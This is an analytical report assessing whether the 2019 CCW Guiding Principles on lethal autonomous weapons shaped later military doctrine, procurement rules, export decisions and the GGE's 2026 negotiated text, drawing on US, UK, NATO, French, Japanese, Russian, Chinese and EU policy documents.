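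The revision does not cite the Geneva principles, so it fails the first of the four tests. Two other facts explain nearly everything that changed. First, the new material has a well-known origin in the five ethical principles that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended on 31 October 2019, two weeks before the CCW parties met. The defence secretary adopted them the following February. Second, the Pentagon's rules call for officials to revise or cancel a directive within about ten years, and this one was just over ten years old in 2023.

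The revision gave the armed forces some more freedom in at least one respect. It extended the exemption from senior approval to supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects such as incoming missiles. The change is modest and probably reasonable, since more navies now operate ships without crews.

Diplomacy may have affected the timing of the new directive. Three weeks after it appeared, the United States presented a political declaration on responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague, and an up-to-date national policy helped it argue that such declarations were enough. If so, the wider debate, which included the GGE, influenced the timing. It is much harder to connect any sentence of the directive to the eleven principles. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI memo did not replace the 2023 version, which was still the governing policy in February, when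 OpenAI published Pentagon contract terms that cited it.

### Britain and NATO

Britain set out its earlier policy in a 2017 manual on uncrewed aircraft. The Ministry of Defence said it had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any, and would always keep its weapons under human control. This promise was easier to keep than it sounds because the manual used "autonomous" only for machines that could understand higher-level intent, which no weapon in service could do.

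In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy on AI in defence. Its five ethical principles cover human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. An annex on lethal autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates.

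Parts of the British policy closely resemble the guiding principles. Its principle on responsibility requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of human control throughout their life cycle, which is close to principle (b). The phrase "context-appropriate" resembles the end of principle (c), which refers to operational context. But British officials had submitted a paper to the GGE in August 2018, over a year before the parties endorsed the principles, that described human control at each stage of a weapon's development and use. The life-cycle approach in a British policy four years later is therefore weak evidence that the principles influenced it. The ministry also developed its five ethical principles with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked on civilian AI.

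The 2020 exercise may have contributed to the detail. After the September session, Britain submitted another paper, *The human role in autonomous warfare*, which Bruun describes as elaborating further on the type and degree of human involvement. Officials find it easier to write a policy after they have had to explain their position to other governments. Any such effect would come from the talks in general as much as from the eleven principles.

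JSP 936, a directive that the ministry issued in November 2024, turned the ethical principles into duties. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, teams must assess ethical risks throughout a project, and the riskiest projects need more senior approval. These duties are new and take time and staff, so JSP 936 does well on two of the four tests. Assessing risk over the life cycle also matches principle (g). However, JSP 936 gets its authority from the 2022 policy, and it covers all uses of AI in defence, including office software. Even without the guiding principles, a ministry that wanted to adopt AI quickly and avoid scandal would have had good reason to write such a directive.

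NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of its AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The strategy's public summary does not mention the CCW principles and refers in general terms to existing and widely accepted ethical, legal and policy commitments.

The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles are a likelier source for NATO's wording than the 2019 Guiding Principles. Both the Pentagon and NATO texts call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI. Both also require the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. Four of NATO's headings closely match American ones. NATO added an explicit commitment to international law, but most allies would have wanted that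 in any such document.

NATO's principle on governability refers to "appropriate human-machine interaction", a phrase that may have come from the GGE. It seems to be the document's strongest candidate for a trace of the guiding principles. The Pentagon's version does not use the phrase, and several allies had negotiated over that term in the GGE in 2018 and 2019. But engineers had used it for decades, and Britain and the United States preferred similar language over "human control" anyway.

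### France and Japan

France took its position before the parties endorsed the principles. In April 2019 the defence minister, Florence Parly, said France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control. She also announced a defence ethics committee, which began work in January 2020.

In its April 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, the committee advised France to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could act without any human control and alter their own rules of operation. It considered lethal weapons with some autonomous functions acceptable if commanders kept control and the forces met conditions on risk, legal compliance, training and trust in the system.

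This was a useful clarification for officers and engineers. The committee also wrote with the Geneva talks in mind, so the opinion may pass a generous version of the citation test. But the ban repeats what Parly had already promised, and it required France to give up very little, because the committee defined full autonomy so narrowly that no weapon France had or was planning came close to it. The conditions on partly autonomous weapons are more demanding, but they mainly apply French ideas about command. The constitution makes the government responsible for the armed forces, and a weapon that could ignore orders would break that chain of responsibility, so a French committee hardly needed principle (d) to reach this conclusion.

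French officials did cite the principles when writing for other diplomats. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), a proposal to the GGE, refers to principle (k) in support of the CCW as the right forum. GGE delegations already agreed on the principles, so quoting them was a natural way to begin a proposal. Principle (k) is of no use to a battalion commander, because it is about where states should discuss these weapons.

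Japan changed even less in substance. In March 2019 it told the GGE that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons and that meaningful human control was essential. It has repeated this since, including in a 2024 submission to the UN. The defence ministry published a basic policy on AI in July 2024 and guidelines on AI in military equipment in June 2025. The guidelines mainly cover research and procurement, and set out a procedure for applying the existing position. Japan's constitution and post-war politics are probably enough to explain its caution. The 2024 policy is also a response to a shrinking population, which leaves the armed forces short of recruits.

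### Russia and China

Russia's defence ministry approved a concept in 2022 for developing and using weapons with AI. People outside Russia know it mostly from what Russian diplomats have told the GGE, so it is hard to say how much it affects the armed forces. The diplomats describe it as keeping people responsible for using the weapons and treating existing IHL as sufficient. Russia had held the second view since the talks began, so that part of the concept is not new.

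The Russian submissions also list ways to keep control of an autonomous weapon, such as limiting its types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and making sure someone can intervene or deactivate the weapon. The 2019 principles contain no such list, but many of the 2020 commentaries do. Russia is less likely than a NATO member to have taken its language from the Pentagon, so this is a plausible example of the GGE changing how a sceptical government described its doctrine.

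*Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a compilation by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, includes a 2022 Russian paper on the application of international law. The paper is difficult to use as evidence of a change in doctrine because governments write such papers to persuade other governments, in this case that existing law is enough and a treaty is unnecessary. A list of sensible limits helps to make that argument whether or not any Russian officer has orders to observe them. The Russian armed forces were also fighting in Ukraine at the time, and the war gave them much stronger reasons than the principles did to revise their ideas about drones.

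The same compilation includes China's 2022 working paper, which is a negotiating position and not a doctrine for the Chinese armed forces. The paper distinguishes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. A weapon is unacceptable if it meets all five criteria: it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, attacks indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that take it beyond human expectations. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them.

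China had already listed the five characteristics in a paper to the GGE in April 2018, so the main addition in 2022 was the second category. It required human control and compliance with IHL for acceptable weapons, which brought China closer to the language of the principles and to the two-part approach that France, Germany and others were proposing by then. Hardly any armed force would want a weapon that it could never switch off, so the 2022 paper would have required China to give up almost nothing and is very weak evidence about Chinese military doctrine.

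### How strong is the case for influence?

A defender of the principles could reasonably object that citations are a poor measure of their influence. Governments send lawyers, engineers and officers to the GGE, as the United States noted with approval in its commentary, and some of these people also write or review doctrine at home. They can bring back an idea such as human responsibility over the life cycle without citing the principles. The 2020 exercise gave them another opportunity to influence doctrine, because a ministry that has to write under each of eleven headings may find that it has little to say under one of them. Canada gave a one-line answer on principle (f), a gap that an official might notice and later fill.

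The timing is also consistent with some influence from the principles. Before 2019 only a few governments had published anything detailed on autonomous weapons, and by 2025 most large Western armed forces had some policy on AI or autonomy. These policies agree on human responsibility, legal review and testing more closely than they had to. Even Russia and China, which share few of NATO's assumptions, at least described their positions in similar terms. Without the principles, armed forces might still have adopted policies, but with less agreement between them.

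This argument makes some indirect influence likely, but other causes could fully explain every step without the Guiding Principles. Armed forces began to use much more AI after 2019, and large organisations tend to write rules for the risky technologies they adopt. The Pentagon's ethical principles were available as a model and directly influenced NATO. Legal review and the chain of command were long-standing obligations that any competent lawyer would have included.

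France and Germany quoted the guiding principles in a proposal to the GGE, but the American directive and the summary of NATO's strategy cite only their own ethical principles. This doesn't prove anything alone, but officials who thought the guiding principles bound their armed forces, even politically, would probably have mentioned them in the documents those forces have to follow.

None of these governments publicly gave up a weapon it wanted because of the 2019 text. France and China renounced weapons that nobody was building, and the United States slightly widened an exemption. JSP 936 imposes real work on British officials, but that work comes from a national AI policy. Any influence the principles had probably did not require governments to give up anything they wanted, and that kind of influence does least to restrain an armed force under pressure.

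### Norms that grow out of practice

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss give a reason to expect declarations to have little effect on doctrine. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they argue that research on norms pays too much attention to public debate. In the usual account, states discuss a problem, agree on a standard and then change their conduct to meet it. Bode and Huelss think standards also arise from conduct. Armed forces design, test and operate weapons in certain ways, these ways become routine, and people come to regard them as appropriate.

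A norm in this sense is a shared understanding of what is normal and acceptable, whether or not it is humane. The 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* applies the argument to air defence. Navies and armies have used systems such as Phalanx and Patriot for decades to shoot down missiles and aircraft. These weapons can detect, track and fire on a target by themselves when the crew selects an automatic mode. A person supervises and can intervene, but may have only seconds to do so and must rely largely on what the system displays.

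The risks became clear in 2003, when American Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. The crews were formally in control but poorly placed to question the system's output. The armed forces that used Patriot kept it in service and changed procedures and software. Bode and Huelss argue that many such decisions gradually establish that a brief chance to veto an attack counts as adequate human control, though no conference ever agreed to that.

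Many of the states negotiating the principles already owned air defence systems with automatic modes, and they would not have accepted a text that made those systems unlawful. This helps to explain why principle (c) is loose enough to allow all such systems. The American commentary likewise offered rules the Pentagon already had as the meaning of that principle. The principles may even have strengthened existing practice by giving governments an agreed text that their weapons already complied with.

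The argument has limits. It is hard to tell whether a routine reflects a belief about what is appropriate or just the fact that missiles move faster than people can react. The ICRC's account of how armed forces use autonomous weapons shows that practice can also be stricter than declarations, and states could have based a much more demanding text on those habits. Written rules sometimes change practice as well. Directive 3000.09 has required American programme managers to seek approvals they would otherwise have avoided, and it could do so because it came from an authority they had to obey.

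The most important difference between the directive and the principles may be that a programme manager who ignores the directive can lose the approval to build a weapon, while nobody in Geneva can withhold anything from an army that ignores principle (g). Bode and Huelss's work also suggests that change would matter most in procurement. If fielded weapons set the standard for human control, a ministry does more to protect it by refusing to buy a drone its operators cannot supervise than by publishing another statement.

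## Did the principles change how weapons are bought and built?

The principles seem to have changed little about how armed forces buy and build weapons. The European Union refuses to fund some autonomous weapons, but its lawmakers had drafted that rule by April 2019, seven months before the CCW parties endorsed the principles. Japan's 2025 guidelines for defence research are the most likely case of influence, since they mention the principles and repeat a phrase from one of them. American purchasing rules rely on the Pentagon's own policies. Governments keep most legal reviews and many contracts secret, so the principles may have had effects that outsiders cannot see.

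### Where a principle could affect a purchase

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, describes six phases that defence procurement usually follows. A ministry decides what its forces need, writes technical requirements, looks for suppliers and invites bids, chooses a supplier, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result. The study adds that software projects often run several of these phases at once.

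A general principle changes a purchase only if someone turns it into a condition that a supplier or an official can fail to meet. Principles (c), (e), (f) and (g) could become such conditions. The conditions in the table are invented examples.

| Stage | Principles | A condition that would apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | (c), (g) | The operator can call off an attack until five seconds before impact |
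| Tender | (f), (g) | Bidders explain how they protect the weapon against false signals and what risks remain |
| Legal review | (e) | Lawyers approve the design before the ministry signs a contract |
| Testing | (c), (g) | Ordinary crews operate the weapon in heavy rain and under jamming |
| Contract | (f), (g) | The supplier repeats the tests after each software update and reports security breaches |
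| Export licence | (f) | Officials assess whether the buyer might lose the weapon or pass it on |

The written requirement probably matters most. If a navy forgets to ask for a way to call off an attack, the engineers may design a weapon without one, and adding it later is slow and expensive. The contract is next in importance, because it sets what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for failures.

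Principle (e) is the easiest to apply to a purchase, because Additional Protocol I already requires legal review from the first study of a weapon to its adoption. Principle (f) is harder to apply at the last stage, because it calls for considering proliferation when states develop or acquire a weapon but does not mention selling one.

### What SIPRI found

Goussac and Boulanin examined how armed forces are speeding up their purchases of AI, and whether the faster procedures still implement legal duties and commitments on responsible use. They reviewed public statements, policy documents and research, interviewed officials and other experts, and held a closed workshop. Canada's defence department and the Dutch defence ministry funded the work. They chose Ukraine, the United States and Britain as illustrative case studies, not as a sample of world practice.

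All three countries are working more closely with suppliers, trying new ways to check that systems are safe and lawful, and often fielding an early version of a product and improving it later. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that it "remains difficult to establish" how the countries apply their commitments on responsible AI within these procedures. This conclusion is about public evidence, and officials may be doing more or less than they publish.

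Britain illustrates the gap. Its 2024 procurement model limits equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. The model brings in experts to challenge assumptions at the start of a programme, but it does not explain how officials should apply the ministry's commitments on responsible AI. In November 2025 the ministry began a pilot scheme that tests AI models against its own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Principle (g) calls for this kind of risk assessment, but Britain's 2022 AI policy is enough to explain the scheme.

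Brave1, a Ukrainian state body, runs an online market where military units can order directly from more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly must first pass a legal and ethical review covering Ukrainian law, IHL and NATO-compatible standards, but few details of the review are public. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence, because it does not want anything to slow innovation during the war.

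The study also explains why general principles are hard to write into contracts. A ministry can require a gun to hit a target three kilometres away with nine shots out of ten, and check this on a range. It is much harder to require software to recognise ambulances reliably in places where nobody has tested it. Tests of machine-learning systems reveal only some of the ways they might fail, and engineers often cannot explain why a system produced a particular result. Suppliers may refuse to disclose their methods. They also update their software, so the version in service a year later may not be the one that passed the tests.

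Goussac and Boulanin argue that a responsible buyer should ask whether it needs AI for the task at all, be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and settle who is responsible for each decision. They recommend that states:

- refer explicitly to their commitments in procurement rules, and apply them from the requirements stage onwards
- publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods
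- discuss procurement in international talks on military AI

The recommendations suggest that few commitments, from Geneva or elsewhere, have reached the contract stage, because states that already did these things routinely would have little need for the advice.

The study barely mentions the guiding principles. It compares nine sets of principles published between 2019 and 2025, including those of the Pentagon, NATO and Japan, but leaves out the eleven from Geneva. Scope may explain part of the omission, since most of the nine cover military AI in general, but not all of it, since one is a 2025 declaration specifically about human control in AI-enabled weapons. The study mentions in passing that states agreed high-level principles in the GGE and should now put them into practice. Its two authors, who specialise in this field, evidently did not regard the 2019 text as a main reference for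 people who buy weapons.

### The European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund has about €9.5 billion to spend between 2021 and 2027 on joint research and development by companies from different countries. Under Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the fund cannot pay for projects for lethal autonomous weapons that would strike humans if people could not exercise "meaningful human control" over which targets the weapon chooses and attacks. It can still pay for work on early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

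This looks like the kind of effect supporters of the principles might hope for. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for Article 36, calls the regulation the first binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 EU governments voted for it. Turek also points out that the same article of the regulation separately excludes anything that international law prohibits. This suggests that the lawmakers did not think existing law was enough, whereas principle (a) goes no further than existing law.

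The endorsement came too late to be the cause. The European Commission proposed the fund on 13 June 2018, according to a Council of the European Union note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (January 2019). The Commission's draft mentioned weapons that carry out lethal strikes without human control only in its preamble, which said their funding should depend on developments in international law. The European Parliament called for an international ban in September 2018 and added the exclusion during the negotiations. Its first version covered weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", and the final version narrowed this to strikes against humans.

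By 18 April 2019, the preamble of the European Parliament's official position contained almost the final wording. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (May 2019) reproduces that position. According to the accompanying note, most of the text matched an understanding negotiators for the Parliament and the governments had reached on 19 February.

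The GGE may still have influenced the clause earlier, since its list of possible principles dates from August 2018. But that list did not mention meaningful human control, and the Parliament's wording is closer to what campaigners wanted. The endorsement might also have made it harder for governments to drop the clause before they adopted the regulation in April 2021, though nothing in the drafting history suggests that they tried.

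The exclusion therefore does well on two of the four tests, novelty and cost, but it cannot be credited to the principles. The cost is also fairly small, because member states may develop the same weapons with their own money. The regulation does not define meaningful human control, and the clause would probably not cover a drone that hunts empty vehicles or radars.

Enforcement begins with an ethics self-assessment that companies fill in when they apply. They must say which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. For systems that support human decisions, they must also explain how people will keep meaningful control. The Commission and independent experts then screen the proposals, look more closely at those that raise serious issues, and must reject any they find ethically unacceptable.

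ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups that oppose the arms trade, calls the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise. It adds that members of the European Parliament and the EU's ombudsman have repeatedly complained about a lack of transparency. ENAAT campaigns against the fund, so its judgement is predictable. But the point about transparency is hard to dismiss, because without seeing the decisions on individual proposals, outsiders cannot tell whether the clause has stopped a weapon, discouraged companies from proposing one, or made no difference.

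### Japan's research guidelines

Japan is a better example. The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) calls the 2019 principles a key achievement of the CCW talks. It also sets conditions that can end a project. Few other documents that mention the principles include such conditions.

The procedure first sorts projects by whether the AI's output affects a destructive function. If it does not, the project counts as low-risk and the office in charge mostly does its own assessment. Any other project goes to a legal and policy review before it begins. The reviewers ask whether soldiers could use the planned weapon lawfully under IHL and domestic law, and whether it would be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates with no human involvement. The ministry cancels any project that fails the review.

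Projects that pass count as high-risk and face a technical review at several points, such as before the design is approved and before testing. Reviewers check, among other things, whether operators can step in at the right moment, whether the design discourages them from relying too much on the AI, and whether the developers have considered security. These questions cover much of principles (c) and (g) and the part of (f) on hacking, but none of them deals with proliferation.

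One requirement seems to take wording directly from the principles. It rules out a lethal system that operates without any human involvement, lacks "an appropriate level of human judgment" and cannot operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The second quoted phrase is the wording of principle (d), and the first is close to the wording of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. However, the English text is a provisional translation, and a translator who knew the principles may have used their wording.

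Japan's guidelines cite the Guiding Principles, though in a background chapter that also describes American, French and British policies. They also go beyond what Japan told the GGE in March 2019, when it said it would not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, by adding a review with the power to cancel a project.

The third test is harder for the principles to pass. The ministry says it based its requirements on a working paper that Japan submitted to the UN in May 2024, and that its 2024 AI strategy called for guidelines. It compares its technical requirements with other countries' ethical principles, and an appendix shows how to check the requirements with a Pentagon toolkit. When the defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced the guidelines on 6 June 2025, he said they were meant to manage risk and give companies predictability. He did not mention the principles, according to the ministry's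 transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025). Japan would probably have written something similar without them, perhaps with a different phrase about the chain of command.

How much the guidelines constrain weapons development depends on how strictly the ministry applies them. Its own officials screen the projects, which The Japan Times noted makes objectivity a challenge, and they need companies to disclose information about their AI. The guidelines cover research and development, so they don't apply to buying a finished foreign drone, and the ministry decides case by case how to handle projects that had already begun. A cancelled project would be strong evidence that the guidelines constrain development, but the ministry has little reason to publicize one.

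But pressure to adopt uncrewed systems and military AI is growing. Japan set aside ¥100.1 billion in its 2026 budget for uncrewed systems, including some for targeting and attack, according to the Defense Ministry's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026). A ministry official later warned that Japanese forces would struggle to work with American forces if they could not keep up with the Americans' use of AI, Adnkronos reported in *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry still wants to keep humans involved while making as much use of AI as it can.

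The ministry also says in the guidelines that it will consider revising the requirement on human involvement if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should rely on. The principles may matter here mainly as an early product of talks that Japanese officials continue to follow.

### Do more states review their weapons?

If principle (e) had an effect, more states should be reviewing new weapons, or reviewing them more carefully. Before the principles were adopted, SIPRI (2017) warned that only a very limited number of states were known to have a formal review procedure. Its compendium described the procedures of nine: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The compendium relied on answers to a questionnaire, so it was not a full count, but it gives an idea of how small the group was.

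Since then, Australia has convened three expert meetings on legal reviews of autonomous weapons. The first was in Sydney in March 2023. Experts from eight states attended the second, in April 2024, according to an abstract quoted in Barnold Law's *Weapons* (2024). *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland and Liivoja, 2025) summarises the third, held in Geneva in March 2025.

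Governments that already do reviews are comparing methods, which is useful, but the meetings do not show that more governments have started doing reviews. New Zealand and Norway took part in 2024 and were already among SIPRI's nine. Australia also had its own reasons to organise the meetings. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, and it had explained its national controls on autonomous weapons to the GGE before November 2019.

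A rise in the number of states that review their weapons would be hard to detect. Neither Article 36 nor principle (e) requires a state to announce that it has a review procedure or to publish the results. Ministries often have good reasons to keep reviews secret, since a review may describe a weapon's weaknesses in detail. An outsider therefore usually cannot tell whether a state reviews every weapon or none, and is even less likely to learn that lawyers made engineers change a design.

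The quality of reviews may matter more than their number. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods of warfare but defines none of these terms. If a supplier updates a drone's target-recognition software every month, it is unclear which updates make the drone a new weapon. Software that only recommends targets to an officer may not count as a weapon at all. Principle (e) doesn't answer these questions either. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts could require further assessments as the software changes and oblige suppliers to hand over the documents reviewers need.

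### American drones and the January 2026 memo

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be cheap enough that the forces could afford to lose many of them. Such purchases normally take several years, so to meet the deadline officials used a procedure that avoids the usual federal purchasing regulations and lets them try out commercial products quickly.

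Replicator is weaker evidence against the principles than it may seem, because none of the eleven limits how many autonomous weapons a state may buy. The programme would conflict with them only if haste led officials to skip legal reviews, weaken tests or accept weapons that operators could not properly direct. The Pentagon said that the programme would follow Directive 3000.09, its ethical principles for AI and its 2022 plan for responsible AI, but Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how officials could apply them in the time available.

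The 2022 plan dealt with contracts more directly than the Guiding Principles did. It called for standard contract language on independent testing, monitoring a system's performance, and what to do if forces could not use a system in line with the Pentagon's ethical principles. These clauses would put much of guiding principle (g) into practice, but their stated source is the Pentagon's own principles.

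In a memo signed on 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He also told officials to put language allowing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could no longer forbid uses the law allows. This policy is consistent with the guiding principles, which add no prohibitions of their own.

The memo soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Anthropic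 sued in March.

Neither side based its position on the guiding principles. Anthropic's limits came from its own policies and went further than anything in the 2019 text. The contract terms OpenAI published in February referred to American law and Directive 3000.09. The argument was about who decides how much autonomy a weapon may have, so the principles would have been an obvious source to cite if they had become a normal standard for contracts.

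Anthropic does pass the fourth test, because it gave up government business to keep its limits. It made those limits a condition of sale, and the Pentagon took them seriously enough to punish the company for them. By contrast, no government is known to have turned down or lost a supplier over a guiding principle.

### Exports and principle (f)

One of the best-documented transfers of a weapon with autonomous functions involves the Kargu-2, a small armed drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 the UN's panel of experts on Libya reported that pro-government forces there had used such drones in 2020 against retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator, and it treated the drone's arrival in Libya as a breach of the UN arms embargo. The panel did not establish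 that any of the drones had chosen and attacked a person on its own.

Turkey is a party to the CCW, so it was one of the states that endorsed principle (f) in November 2019. The drones were in use in Libya within months. Turkey may have decided to send them before the endorsement, too early for the principle to affect the decision. But even a later decision would not clearly have breached it. Turkish officials could have followed (f) by considering the risk of proliferation and still concluded that helping an ally mattered more. A binding embargo had already failed to keep the drones out of Libya, so a request to consider proliferation probably would not have kept them out either.

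This single wartime transfer, by a government with a strong interest in the outcome, cannot show that principle (f) never influences an export. A licensing official may have refused a sale with the principle in mind, but governments rarely publish their reasons for such refusals, and buyers and manufacturers usually prefer to keep quiet about them.

The EU's rules show how weakly purchasing policy and export policy can be connected. The regulation on the European Defence Fund states twice that it does not affect member states' discretion over arms exports, so national governments still decide whether to allow sales of the finished weapon. Companies must still notify the Commission before they transfer ownership of the results of funded work to an entity outside the EU and its associated countries, and the fund can demand its money back if the transfer harms the EU's security interests.

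Export controls have changed in other ways. In 2025 Russia blocked several additions to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and sensitive technology. A growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on the proposed items anyway, SIPRI reports, and the EU strengthened the wording on risk assessment in its common rules on arms exports. The Wassenaar and EU rules both predate the principles by more than a decade, and the war in Ukraine and the rivalry with Russia and China are enough to explain why governments wanted them tighter.

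## How much of the 2019 text survives in later drafts?

Six of the eleven guiding principles have a recognisable successor in the set of elements that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026. Principles (a), (b), (d) and (e) changed fairly little, while (c) and (g) grew into lists of practical measures. The other five disappeared or left only a trace. The later texts also added material, such as a description of the weapons and some prohibitions. Most of it came from sources other than the principles, and states cut a good deal of it in the last week of the talks.

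### Proposals and reports in 2022 and 2023

In March 2022 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States proposed a non-binding document called "Principles and Good Practices". It started from the agreed principles and added practical measures, such as operator training, controls that operators can understand, and procedures for investigating incidents. The American commentary of 2020 had already listed most of these measures. The proposal was the closest thing to a direct successor of the 2019 text, and it would have required its sponsors to do very little that was new.

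Other governments wanted stricter rules. In July 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden suggested that states outlaw lethal weapons operating entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The reference to a chain of command recalls principle (d), but the ban does not come from the principles. Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and several others submitted a draft of a binding protocol that would have required meaningful human control.

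The GGE as a whole could agree on much less. It met for ten days in March and July 2022. The conclusions in its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) mostly repeat that IHL applies and that accountability cannot pass to machines. They add the existing legal rule that a state bears international responsibility for wrongful acts involving these weapons.

The report that the GGE adopted in May 2023 went further. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), it concluded that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. Principle (b) had referred to the life cycle only in relation to responsibility. Under the report, states should also, "when necessary", limit the types of target a weapon can engage, limit the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train the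 people who operate it.

The most likely source of these limits is the ICRC, which in May 2021 had recommended limits on targets, duration, geographical scope and scale in nearly the same words. The qualifier "when necessary" let each state decide whether its own weapons needed the limits.

### The December 2025 draft

At the end of 2023 the CCW parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to build on its earlier recommendations and conclusions, which include the guiding principles. In 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text, a working draft he revised during the talks. He later described it as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's previous work, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

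The version of 18 December 2025 begins by characterising the weapons and restating general law. Its third part contains prohibitions and rules on human judgement and control, and the last two cover precautions over the weapons' life cycle and then accountability. The GGE on LAWS had agreed to it only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was settled until the whole text was.

Some of the 2019 wording is easy to recognise in the draft. The draft repeats almost exactly the last sentence of principle (b), under which states should consider human responsibility "across the entire life cycle". It also takes the phrase "within a responsible chain of human command and control" from (d). Its paragraph on legal reviews closely resembles (e), but both follow the wording of Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, so this resemblance is weaker evidence that the draft borrowed from the 2019 text.

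Two of the successors were weaker than the originals. The draft's paragraph on individual accountability covered only use, whereas principle (d) also covers development and deployment. Principle (e) uses "must" for legal reviews, but the draft listed them among the things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". This made little sense for parties to Additional Protocol I, which are already required to conduct these reviews. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked the GGE to delete the phrase, mainly because the campaign wanted the whole section to become binding.

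Elsewhere the draft was much more specific than the principles. It prohibited the use of a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. Where principle (c) had referred to human-machine interaction, the draft listed five measures:

- a human assessment of legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
- limits on scale, including target types, duration, area and the number of engagements
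- no significant change to the mission's parameters without human intervention
- timely deactivation, a self-destruct mechanism or something similar
- a defined perimeter, with use only against military objects

In later drafts, principle (g), on risk, became provisions on realistic testing, training, and steps to counter biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

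### The last week of bargaining

In den Bosch circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and included it in a draft final report in July. UNODA also lists further suggestions from the chair, new wording for the characterisation on 31 August and a revised report on 3 September. When the final session opened, he reminded delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegates reached agreement during the night of Friday 4 September, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

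Several safeguards disappeared that week. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, compared the June draft with the published report and found that the GGE had removed:

- the ban on using a weapon when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires
- the commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully
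- a provision that states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what a weapon does
- the review of later changes to a weapon's targeting functions
- the limit on the number of engagements
- the rule against substantial changes to targets or mission parameters without human action or approval

The last item is less certain than the others. On the evening of the adoption, Turkey was still interpreting a sub-paragraph on mission parameters. Delegates either deleted it within hours or kept a weaker version that no longer contains the June rule.

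In the argument over the first deletion, states disagreed about whether the clause was new law. 한겨레21 reports that Israel said IHL requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the information available before an attack, and that lawful use does not depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. Israel suggested keeping only the reference to limiting those effects. The United States thought the clause duplicated another paragraph. Austria answered that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law.

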